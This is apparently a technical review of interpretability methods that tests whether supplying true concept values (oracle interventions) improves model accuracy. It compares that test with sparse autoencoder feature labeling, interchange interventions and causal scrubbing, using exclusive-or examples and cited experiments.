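When b = 3, c = 1 and u = 0, the right answer is 1. If the model wrongly estimates ĉ = 0, then z is 0, and the head recovers u = 0 correctly but outputs 0, which is too low by 1. If the researcher then sets ĉ to its true value of 1 but leaves z at 0, the head computes u as 1 XOR 0 = 1 and outputs 4, which is too high by 3.

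The correction has moved the error from c to u. The activation z contained the old, wrong value of ĉ, and the head needed that value to decode z. Across all inputs, the expected squared error rises from p to b²p, so the harm is (b² − 1)p. With p = 0.1 and b = 3, the expected squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

The theorem is correct, but "any amount" sounds worse than it is. In this construction, the share of wrong answers is p both before and after the correction, because the same inputs go wrong. The loss grows without limit only because the researchers can make b as large as they like, which also spreads out the right answers. Relative to the variance of those answers, (b² + 1)/4, the harm is always less than 4p. The result refutes the claim that the two conditions guarantee safe corrections, but it doesn't show that a nearly perfect concept predictor can produce disastrous accuracy.

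### Harmful steps in the bird task

Corrections usually come a few at a time, so Verghese and colleagues also measured the effect of partial corrections. They chose 80 sets of 50 concepts from the bird data and trained models with 32 activations in addition to the concepts. For each model, they tested 512 random orders of correction. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose above its starting value at any point before the last correction.

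The exclusive-or network where f2 is wrong whenever f1 is shows why the accuracy after each correction matters, as well as the final accuracy. Correcting both features raises accuracy from 0.90 to 1.00 in either order, but correcting f1 first lowers it to 0.80 along the way, while correcting f2 first leaves it at 0.90 until f1 is also corrected.

The researchers first trained models with the loss that Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed, which rewards good answers when every concept is correct. This *endpoint training* made full correction beneficial on average. Even so, 91.2% of paths passed through a harmful state. They then added a penalty on harmful steps:

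L_mono = E[ max(0, loss after correcting one more concept − loss before) ]

With the penalty, 51.4% of paths were harmful. The largest harm found along the paths fell from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy before correction hardly changed (78.2% and 78.1%).

The harms counted in the first percentage are common but small. Any rise in loss above 10⁻⁸ counted as harmful. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports an uncorrected loss of 0.739 for similar bird models, and even a worst-case rise of 0.0054 is less than 1% of that.

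Harm was greater when the chosen concepts explained less of the bird's species. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the head then relies on particular combinations of concept values and extra activations. Correcting one concept without updating the rest can create an off-manifold activation. This can happen even when the list of concepts is complete, if those concepts usually occur together.

### Less harm with less help

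A model could reduce the harm from corrections simply by responding less to them. To check for this, Lai and colleagues split each correction's effect on loss into harm, the average increase, and useful gain, the average decrease. Each average counts inputs that moved the other way as zero, so the average change in loss is harm minus useful gain. This split helps when testing labels because an unused feature produces neither harm nor gain, while errors that cancel can produce a lot of both.

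The researchers repeated the bird experiment with 80 newly drawn sets of concepts and confirmed that the penalty reduced the harm along the paths. But in all 80 sets the penalised model had a higher loss than the unpenalised one before correction, after some corrections and after all of them. On average, its loss was 0.0111 higher at the start and 0.0069 higher at the points of greatest harm. Its harm, measured as the rise from the starting loss, was therefore 0.0042 lower, even though its corrected predictions were worse. When the researchers rescaled both models' confidence, the difference in loss after correction was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the penalised model still started out worse.

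In a second experiment, penalised and unpenalised models had identical starting predictions, so they could differ only in how they responded to corrections. The penalised models had 8.5% of the unpenalised models' harm from correcting single concepts, but also only 9.3% of their useful gain. Scaling down the unpenalised models' responses gave nearly the same average results.

One possible reason appears in the original exclusive-or network, where correcting f1 changes 18% of the answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. A penalty that counts every individual increase in loss includes the 2% but does not offset it with the 18%, so the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty is to stop using f1. Lai and colleagues found evidence for this in the bird models, where 83% of the penalty remaining on the training images after training came from steps that lowered the loss on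 average. They call this a candidate explanation, which seems right because they did not test a penalty without this flaw.

An edit that raises overall accuracy can still do damage. In the bird experiment by Shi and colleagues, the edit corrected 60.7% of the wrong answers but also changed 9.9% of the right ones. Reporting both figures makes it easier to tell whether a label is wrong or other parts of the network depend on the feature's errors.

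### Correct states that spoil a solution

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) moved a whole internal state from a successful run into a failing one, which seems like a generous way to supply the truth. They had first found that language models carry information about their own mistakes. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its written solution to a maths problem would end in a wrong answer. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95. Using only the first step of each solution, it reached 0.79, while a classifier using that step's text reached 0.59.

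The researchers then took problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They recorded activations from a correct solution and put them into a new attempt, either replacing the existing activations or mixing the two:

h̃ = (1 − α) h_wrong + α h_correct

They also tried subtracting the probe's error direction. The table gives the accuracy on these problems.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
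|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Replace with the correct solution's activations | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Mix, α = 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Mix, α = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Subtract the error direction, strength 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Subtract the error direction, strength 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it.

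The transplants are poor evidence for that conclusion. Replacing the activations made accuracy collapse from 0.65, so the edit disrupted something the model needed. If the activations had no influence on the solution, accuracy would have stayed the same. Besides an error signal, an activation from another solution reflects which step that solution has reached, which numbers it has computed and which word comes next, and these may not fit the text already written in the new attempt. The researchers describe the transplanted states as "incompatible with surrounding computation".

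The mixture results support the same conclusion. In both models, an equal mixture of the original and correct activations did far more damage than full replacement, although it moved the activations only half as far. The average of two usable states may itself be unusable, which would explain this much more easily than the correct state merely lacking causal influence. A good control would be to transplant activations between two correct solutions to the same problem. If accuracy fell just as much, errors would not explain the fall.

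Subtracting the error direction is a more targeted test. It didn't help the smaller model, but it raised the larger model's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.47. The larger model's scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the test may have included as few as 15 problems, and the improvement may be just two more right answers. In a separate steering experiment that wasn't limited to these problems, the best improvement was 4 percentage points for the larger model and 3 for the smaller one. These results are reasonable evidence that the direction doesn't strongly control accuracy, but not that it has no effect.

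None of these edits was an oracle intervention on the error signal. If the feature's label is "this solution is going wrong", its true value in a failing solution is high, so subtracting it makes the value false. An oracle intervention would raise the signal wherever the model had made a mistake but the signal had stayed low. The test would be whether the model then went back and corrected the step. The label could be right even if removing the signal never repaired a solution.

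### Transplants that work

Other experiments show that whole-state transplants can succeed when there is less for them to conflict with. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* took activations from a model's step-by-step solution and inserted them at the end of a prompt asking only for the answer, before the model had written anything. At least one such transplant into LLaMA 3.1 8B gave the right answer for 99.5% of a set of grade-school maths problems, including many where the step-by-step solution had failed. When the researchers replaced the successful activations with random ones of the same length, only 20.7% still worked.

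"At least one" is a lenient standard, because each problem allowed a transplant from every word of the solution at about half the model's layers. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) built one direction for each question by averaging the activations that had led to the right answer and subtracting half the average of those that had not. They then turned the model's final activation to point in that direction. Across 25 tasks, this raised LLaMA's average accuracy without written reasoning from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it did write out its reasoning.

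The researchers used the correct answers to decide which activations counted as successful, so 85% is not a fair estimate of what the model could do by itself. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy returned to 46%. The gain was therefore specific to each question, and the experiment can't show whether the directions represented how to solve the question or just its answer. But it shows that a model can continue sensibly from a transplanted state, which makes it more likely that the collapse in the study by Yuan and colleagues came from a clash between the edit and the text and activations around it.

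### The right variable without the right function

The failure can also come from the last stage of the network. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on tasks where each prompt contains examples generated by a hidden rule. In linear regression, for instance, the examples follow y = w·x, where the weights w differ between prompts, and the model has to predict y for a new x.

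An ordinary transformer can compare the new x directly with the examples, without working out w. Mittal and colleagues asked whether a model would generalise better if it had to infer the rule. They built a second version in which one network compressed the examples into a short list of numbers, and another predicted the answer from that list and the new x.

On most tasks, a linear probe could accurately recover the hidden variable from the compressed list. Yet the version with this list did no better than the ordinary transformer, either on familiar kinds of input or on harder ones, which used values of x from a wider range than in training or new combinations of familiar rules. Both versions were already so accurate on familiar inputs that there was little left to gain, but there was plenty of room for improvement on the harder inputs in the regression tasks.

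Two more experiments separated the possible causes. First, the researchers added a training loss that pushed the compressed list to match the true variable more closely, but this made almost no difference. Then they removed the loss and replaced the prediction network with the correct function, which for linear regression just multiplies w by x. This greatly improved performance on the harder inputs and essentially solved most of the tasks they tested. The original prediction network had evidently learned an approximation of multiplication that worked over the training range but failed outside it, so a more accurate w couldn't help.

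Nonlinear regression was an exception. Its hidden variable was the full set of weights of another neural network, and the correct function performed badly. Mittal and colleagues suspect that these weights were too hard to infer from the examples. If so, the problem would be the inferred weights after all, and replacing them with the true weights should help, provided the correct function is in place.

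Their experiment differs from an oracle intervention because they trained the model towards the true variable instead of writing it in. They did, however, edit the compressed list in a task about how potions transform stones. Changing the part that represented one rule changed the model's predictions in the way the new rule required, so the prediction network was using the variable. They searched the ordinary transformer in the same way and found no such part. The edit's success makes it less likely that the variable was present but unused in the other tasks, although they did not report the same edit for linear regression.

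The same method can distinguish a bad feature from a bad function in the exclusive-or network. Suppose the network's later layers have learned f1 OR f2, which gives the wrong answer whenever both bits are 1. With the usual error rates, correcting f1 raises accuracy from 0.62 to 0.70, half the expected gain of 0.16. Correcting both features raises it only to 0.75, and since both are then perfect, the remaining errors must come from the later layers. If an exact XOR replaces those layers, accuracy is 0.74 with neither feature corrected and 0.90 with f1 corrected.

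## Can the test check the labels of sparse autoencoder features?

In the exclusive-or network, the true value of c1 is also the number to write into f1. But the label of a sparse autoencoder feature is usually a phrase written by a language model, such as "text about law". A researcher who knows that a passage is about law still has to decide whether to set the feature to 0.5 or 50.

### From activations to labels

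A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of values z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = σ(E(h − b)), ĥ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and σ sets most of the values in z to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the activations, and the matching value in z is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping z sparse, either by penalising the sum of its values or by keeping only the k largest. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, studied autoencoders with up to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active (above zero) on a given token.

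Features are labeled after the autoencoder is trained. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through the models and recorded where each feature was active. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 short extracts per feature, with the active tokens marked, and asked it to describe the feature. Another language model used the description to pick out extracts on which the feature was active (detection) or extracts with the right tokens marked (fuzzing). Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were specific but missed many weaker ones, while descriptions based on the whole range were sometimes too broad.

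Both scores treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little information, because a feature is nearly always at zero. Predicting the feature's average active value when the label applies, and zero otherwise, could capture most of its variation.

### From a label to a number

This argument suggests a rule for an oracle intervention: set the feature to its average active value where the label is true, and to zero elsewhere. If dᵢ is the feature's direction, zᵢ its current value and t the target, the edit is

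h̃ = h + (t − zᵢ) dᵢ

Everything else in h stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

Another rule, used by Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, is to set a feature to a multiple of the largest value in z, because the same constant can have very different effects in different prompts. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried values from 10 to 500 and chose 200. The rule also has to specify the tokens at which to set the feature. The label "text about law" applies to every word in a contract, but the feature may be active only on words like "plaintiff".

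A bad rule can make a correct label fail, as it did in the altered exclusive-or network that needed a 3 and got a 1. So the test checks the label and the rule together. One way to check the rule separately is to keep the feature active exactly where it already was, but replace every value above zero with the average. This doesn't use the label, so any drop in performance comes from the rule.

### Replacing features with their descriptions

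In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to run part of a small language model, Pythia-160M, using the labels of its features. This is the closest large-scale experiment to the oracle test. They first replaced the MLP in the sixth layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time.

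After generating labels, the researchers took 10,000 text extracts and had Llama 3 8B rate, for every label, how strongly the last token of each extract should activate the feature. They computed each rating as an average of the numbers from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability that Llama gave each number. This required 327 million predictions.

A rating is not an activation, so they needed a rule to convert one into the other. They used *quantile normalisation*, which replaces each rating with the real activation of the same rank:

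t = F_real⁻¹(F_rating(s))

Here s is the rating, and each F gives the share of values at or below a given number. An average feature is active on about 0.1% of tokens (32 out of 32,768), so only about the top ten of its 10,000 ratings map to values above zero. The researchers then kept the 32 largest predicted values for each extract, passed them through the transcoder's decoder and let Pythia continue.

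Replacing the MLP with the transcoder raised Pythia's loss to that of a version trained on 25% of the data. Then replacing all the transcoder's real values with predicted ones raised it to that of a version trained on 10–15%. Setting the MLP's output to zero raised the loss about as much. An experiment with a sparse autoencoder at the same layer gave similar results.

Paulo and Belrose mainly blame false positives. If labels correctly predicted inactivity 99% of the time, 32,768 features would still produce about 320 false positives per token, ten times the number of features that should be active. The labels were actually correct around 80% of the time, which implies about 6,500 false positives. Normalisation set many of these to zero, but it also removed some correct predictions.

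The rule is also partly responsible for the poor result, since performance varied with the normalisation even though the labels and ratings stayed the same. When the researchers matched the ratings to the distribution of real activations on the test extracts themselves, the rewritten model did better than one with the MLP's output set to zero. Without any normalisation, it did about as badly as a model that had barely trained.

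This experiment tests whether a label can reproduce a feature, so the best expected result is no loss of performance. An oracle intervention tests whether performance improves when the feature is replaced with the true value of the labeled concept. In the exclusive-or network, "c1" is the correct label for f1, but the true c1 differs from f1 on 20% of inputs. Those differences count as errors in a test of reproduction, but in an oracle test, replacing f1 with c1 on those inputs raises accuracy by 0.16. A label that also described all of f1's mistakes would reproduce it perfectly and leave accuracy at 0.74.

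Llama may recognise a passage about law more reliably than a feature in a much smaller model does, so Paulo and Belrose could in principle have found a gain. But errors in thousands of other features would have hidden any such improvement. Their result is strong evidence that current labels can't replace a whole layer, but much weaker evidence about an oracle intervention on a single feature, where a 1% error rate would affect only 1% of inputs.

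### Predicting the effect of an edit

Some features are easier to describe by what they do to the output than by where they are active. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. To test labels for such features, they proposed *intervention scoring*, which measures how well a label predicts the effect of changing a feature. They raise the feature while the model writes, then calculate how much more probable the label becomes to another language model that reads the text:

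S = E[log p(label | text with the edit)] − E[log p(label | text without it)]

A very strong edit could make the model repeat one word, which would be easy to label. The test therefore compares edits of equal strength, measured by how much they change the model's predicted probabilities.

Features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than features from a randomly initialised one, and their own labels scored higher than randomly assigned labels. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so a feature with no clear pattern of activity may still have an easily described effect.

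Miller and colleagues give an example of a label that describes a feature's activity but not its effect. An automatic label linked the feature to aquarium capacity or the size of a fish population. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with this one in a maths problem, the model wrote about Aquaman instead and still got the right answer.

Bhalla and colleagues ran a similar test with ten topics, such as chess and coffee, and 210 open-ended prompts. Editing sparse autoencoder features was less successful at making the model mention the topic than editing activations with the logit lens, which uses the model's own output vectors for words. The researchers partly blame incorrect feature labels. But the test favors the logit lens, because its directions are designed to correspond to particular output words. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a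 related measure for vision models, the similarity between the edited output and the label.

None of these scores requires the model to answer correctly. A feature that made every text more about law would score well for the label "law", even if the model never used it to recognise legal text.

### Features that never activate

A researcher may choose a feature because its direction is close to that of a concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this practice in a small artificial network that compressed 32 known properties into 8 activations and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained a good sparse autoencoder and a deliberately poor one on these activations. In the good one, all 22 properties had a matching feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Two of those features, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, were never active in 500 examples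 of the property. In the poor one, 3 of the 18 matched features were inactive. The abstract's higher figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and includes matches below the 0.90 threshold.

All five features were inactive for the same reason. In each case, the network had stored two properties in opposite directions, d and −d, and the autoencoder had learned a single feature for both. The feature's values can't be negative, so it was active for only one of the two properties. Bal had ignored the sign when matching directions, as is common, and so counted the feature as a match for both. Keeping the sign would have revealed the problem without any intervention.

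Writing a positive value into such a feature would supply the wrong property, but a negative value can work. When Bal wrote negative values into the good autoencoder's two inactive features, the intended outputs changed 203 and 310 times as much as the others did on average. The autoencoder never produces a negative value, but the edited activation needn't be off-manifold, because the network's own activation moves along −d when the property is present. An oracle intervention could therefore produce a gain through a feature that is never active for its label. That gain would be evidence about the feature's direction but not that its activity tracks the concept.

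Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2. Only seven had a match above a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those features was never active. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including law, astronomy and cryptography, which is more worrying for a label like "text about law". Before any oracle intervention, it's worth running the network on examples where the label is true and counting how often the feature is active.

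Even a feature that is active in the right places may have little effect on the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that the relationship between a feature's activity and a model's behaviour doesn't, in general, determine what an edit will do. They recommend using the gradient of the output F instead. For the oracle edit, this gives

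predicted change ≈ (t − zᵢ) dᵢ · ∇F(h)

In four models, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases where removal had an effect. Linear probes were correct in only 17–35%. The probes did worse than guessing partly because they covered only the last token and often predicted no change, which counted as a mistake. Gradients take little compute and can help find features that might respond to an oracle intervention, but they only work well for fairly small edits. When Guo and colleagues made edits five times as large as a feature's highest observed value, the gradient predictions were badly wrong for most features.

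### When a more specific feature takes over

A feature can also be active in most of the right places but inactive in a few. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short". A more specific feature for "short" was active instead, and it had absorbed the information about the first letter.

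The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a probe for initial S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. Removing the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the answer "S". Removing all of the feature except its component along the probe direction had no significant effect.

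Absorption happens because training rewards sparsity. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. To represent the word "short", two features would each need a value of 1, for a total of 2. One feature pointing halfway between the two directions needs a value of only √2, or about 1.41, for an equally good reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly takes its place.

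An oracle intervention on the main feature can then fail even if the label correctly describes its direction. Suppose an autoencoder splits f1 in the exclusive-or network into two features that add up to it. When f1 is 1, the main feature is 1 half the time and a more specific feature is 1 the other half, whether or not f1 is correct. The researcher then sets the main feature to the true value of c1. If the specific feature is 1, this edit leaves f1 wrongly at 1 when c1 is 0 and raises it to 2 when c1 is 1.

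If f1's two kinds of error are equally common and the later layers treat 2 as 1, accuracy rises to 0.86, short of the 0.90 ceiling. But the later layers might compute the exclusive-or by adding f1 and f2 and checking whether the sum is odd. Then a 2 has the same effect as a 0, and accuracy falls from 0.74 to 0.70.

One solution is to set the activation's total value along the direction, which also includes the specific feature's contribution. This tests more fairly whether the network uses the direction. But it no longer tests whether the label fits the autoencoder's feature, because that feature still doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover.

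### When features overlap

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations at each layer, and the autoencoder used by Miller and colleagues has 65,536 features. That many directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so changing one feature also affects others. If a feature's value is read as a weighted sum of the activations, raising feature j by δ changes the reading of feature k by δ times the cosine similarity of their directions.

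Miller and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error in a simplified linear model. They compare the output probabilities after the edit with those from an ideal edit that changes only the intended feature. Averaged over the choice of feature, the expected squared distance between the two is at most

½‖A‖² { E‖(DᵀD − I)Z‖² + δ²(N − 1)μ }

Here Z contains the true feature values, N is the number of features, μ is the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of features, and ‖A‖ is the most that the later layers can magnify a change. The first term is the error that overlap between features causes without any edit. The second comes from the edit and grows with the square of its size, δ, which is a good reason to avoid values larger than those needed to match the true ones.

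The limit is too loose to be a useful estimate of the error in practice. A standard result on packing directions into a space implies that (N − 1)μ is at least about 27 for this autoencoder. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities is never more than 2, but for an edit of size 200 the limit would exceed 2 unless ‖A‖ were below about 0.002. The linear model also counts every small overlap in full, while many of them have no effect in real encoders.

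Miller and colleagues trained autoencoders with and without a penalty on overlap between features, and adapted Gemma to work with each. They then swapped the features for 12 first names in 30 maths problems, testing every combination. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with no penalty, while accuracy on the maths was similar. So reducing overlap made the edits more reliable, although the researchers had retrained the network. The correct answers didn't depend on the names, so the experiment couldn't show whether supplying a true value improves performance.

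### A matched feature as a control

For a sparse autoencoder feature, another feature that is about as active is a stricter control than a random direction. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used this control in *PSF-Med* with MedGemma 4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. The model sometimes changed its answer about a chest X-ray when they reworded the question. They traced part of the problem to a feature that was more active for formal clinical wording, and set that feature to zero on every input.

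| Features set to zero | Changed answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| The "formal wording" feature | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| A feature with similar average activity | 15.4% | 78.1% |

The matched feature had an average activation of 289, compared with 302 for the target, but its activity was unrelated to the changed answers. Editing it had no effect, so it is unlikely that just any edit of this size would have reduced changed answers. The researchers also set the five next-best predictors of changed answers to zero together, which reduced changed answers only to 14.1%. The target feature had the largest effect, but four further features, whose values changed a lot with the wording, each reduced changed answers by at least 18% of the original rate.

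Setting the feature to zero is not an oracle intervention, because zero is the wrong value when the wording is formal. Supplying the true value probably wouldn't help either, since the correct answer doesn't depend on the wording.

### The missing experiment

No 2026 study appears to have set sparse autoencoder features to true values from human labels and measured the change in task accuracy. Che and Li came close with the feature for familiar entities, but they took its value from a matched question rather than a label. Shi and colleagues raised features for concepts that a detector had marked as present, but in a concept bottleneck model. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with human annotations and describes interventions as a complementary approach. It also mentions SUB, a set of bird images with controlled changes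 to individual concepts. Researchers designed SUB for concept bottleneck models but might be able to adapt it.

First letters would also be convenient to test, because a program can supply the true value for every word. The model could decide whether two words start with the same letter. This would be a better test than asking for a word's first letter, where the true value is the answer. If half the pairs match, and each letter is as common in matching pairs as in non-matching ones, knowing one word's first letter doesn't help predict the answer. The researcher could correct the letter features for one word and compare the gain with the largest gain that the model's errors on the other word would allow.

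## How does the test compare with interchange interventions and causal scrubbing?

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both replace a feature's value with one the network computed on another input, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a number. If the interpretation is correct, an interchange intervention should produce a particular new output, causal scrubbing should leave performance unchanged, and an oracle intervention should improve performance. The same label can therefore do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

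### Swapping values between inputs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes a method in which the researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, matches the algorithm's variables to places in the network, and then swaps values between inputs to check the match.

Their example is a network that adds three numbers. It might first compute x + y, store the result somewhere, and then add z. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), records the activations where x + y is thought to be stored, and inserts them while running the network on (1, 2, 3). If the activations represent x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The correct answers for the two inputs are 15 and 6, so an edit that only carried over the first input's answer would fail. This helps protect against answer leakage. An oracle intervention has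 no equivalent protection because its target is always the correct answer.

The input that receives the value is the *base*, b, and the input that provides it is the *source*, s. For a network N, an algorithm A, a feature f and the matching variable V, a swap succeeds if

N(b, with f set to its value on s) = A(b, with V set to its value on s)

The share of swaps that succeed is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score means every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. The algorithm is then a *causal abstraction* of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory of interpretability.

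The 2021 study applied the method to pairs of sentences with complicated combinations of "every", "some", "no" and "not". The task was to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A BERT model got 88% of the test pairs right and an LSTM got 46%. The proposed algorithm worked out the relation between matching phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences, and combined these relations into an answer.

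For each variable and each candidate place in the network, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly and tried a swap on every ordered pair, for a million swaps in total. They looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap succeeded in both directions. BERT had a sizeable group for almost every variable, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. Probes found the relation between the object phrases in nearly every place they examined, but swaps worked in only a few of them.

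A swap is uninformative if the base and source have the same value for the variable, because the output shouldn't change and even a feature that the network ignores will pass. The researchers therefore required each group to contain at least one pair for which the algorithm predicted a different output. That is a lenient requirement for a group of hundreds of pairs, but they also reported success rates for swaps that changed the output.

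### Learning what to swap

A variable may be spread over several neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network takes two bits, p and q, and computes

h₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20°
h₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20°

It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both bits are 1. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping in the source's p should change the output to "true". But swapping in the source's h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false", because h₁ mixes p and q. If the researcher first rotates the two activations back by 20°, p and q separate. Swapping p then gives a sum of 1.88 and the output "true".

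*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation by training. It keeps the network fixed and learns a set of directions R, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, for the edit

h̃ = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)

This intervention replaces the base input's values along those directions with the source input's and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts R so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. In the original method, the researcher has to choose the number of directions by trial, while a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number.

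Geiger and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on two tasks. In one, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the objects were equal in both pairs or in neither. In the other, a language model compared two sentences that differed in one word, and the proposed variable was whether the word in the first sentence implied the word in the second, as "dog" implies "mammal".

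Further analysis of the second task showed that the supposed implication feature was really a pair of features, with separate directions for the identity of each word. The label "implies" still got a perfect score because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. In the equality task, the researchers could not break the feature down in this way.

### Controlling an answer and judging it

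Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, used distributed alignment search to study how language models judge computer programs. They asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b whether programs the models had written were correct, and checked the answers by running tests. The models were poor judges, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on working and on faulty programs) between 57% and 74%.

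The researchers learned six directions at the point where the model was about to answer "Yes" or "No", using only programs that it had judged correctly. Both models had layers where more than 90% of swaps on new programs produced the intended answer. The researchers then trained a probe on the values along these directions and used its confidence to predict which of the model's judgments were right.

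In Qwen3-Coder this worked fairly well, even for programs in a language the probe had not been trained on, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.67 for a probe on all the activations. In gpt-oss, the layers where swaps almost always succeeded gave an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than random directions. Two earlier layers, where only 54% to 64% of swaps succeeded, did better. Campos and colleagues explain that a high interchange accuracy shows that the directions control the judgment, but not that they can be used to tell whether it is right.

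An oracle intervention wouldn't help much here, because the true value of "this program is correct" would give away the answer to the question.

A swap can also change more than it should. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, measured this in two Qwen3 models using a feature for an entity's type. If they copy the feature's value from Australia to Amsterdam, the model should complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country" instead of "city", but still say that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands. They averaged the scores for these two requirements. Learned subspaces did best, although none cleanly separated the type from other facts. The same pair of scores would be useful for an oracle intervention, which can also repair the target answer while damaging another.

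### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) introduced a method for testing a whole explanation at once. If an explanation lists everything that matters for a behaviour, replacing everything else should leave the behaviour unchanged.

The researcher states the hypothesis as two graphs and a mapping between them. One graph shows the network's computation, divided into parts such as attention heads, and the other shows the proposed algorithm. The mapping assigns each step of the algorithm to a part of the network, and connections between steps must correspond to connections between parts. The mapping doesn't specify which activation stands for which value.

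Suppose the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number in the input is above 3, part B checks the same for the second number, part D combines the two with "or", and part C doesn't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's activation with A's activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both above 3. C's activation can come from any input.

The procedure makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows:

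1. Pick a reference input and start at the network's output.
2. For each important part that feeds into the output, pick a random input on which the matching step of the algorithm has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the unimportant parts that feed into the output, use the activations from one random input.
4. Treat each input chosen in step 2 as a new reference input and repeat the process for the parts further back, until only the network's inputs remain.
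5. Run the network forward with these mixed inputs and score the result.

The replacements come from real inputs because the hypothesis is only that a part carries no relevant information. Setting the part to zero would test the stronger claim that the network can do without it, and might disrupt the network for unrelated reasons.

Redwood Research reports the fraction of performance kept:

fraction kept = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

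L is the average loss, and L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. In a small transformer that checked whether parentheses were balanced, the researchers had identified three attention heads that were mainly responsible for its answers. A hypothesis specifying where the first two heads got their information kept 88% of performance, one for the third head kept 84%, and one for all three kept 72%. Testing the most detailed hypothesis meant combining activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

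They also tested the standard account of "induction", in which a model predicts B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The simple version preserved only 35% of performance. Allowing information to travel by several more routes raised this to 86%. Some of that increase is expected, because a hypothesis that allows more routes permits fewer replacements.

### Three tests on the exclusive-or network

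On the exclusive-or network, all three tests can use the same edit. The researcher replaces f1, and the later layers combine the new value with the existing f2. The tests differ in where the new value comes from:

- In an interchange intervention, it is the f1 of any other input that the network answers correctly.
- In causal scrubbing, it is the f1 of a random input with the same c1, whether or not that f1 is right.
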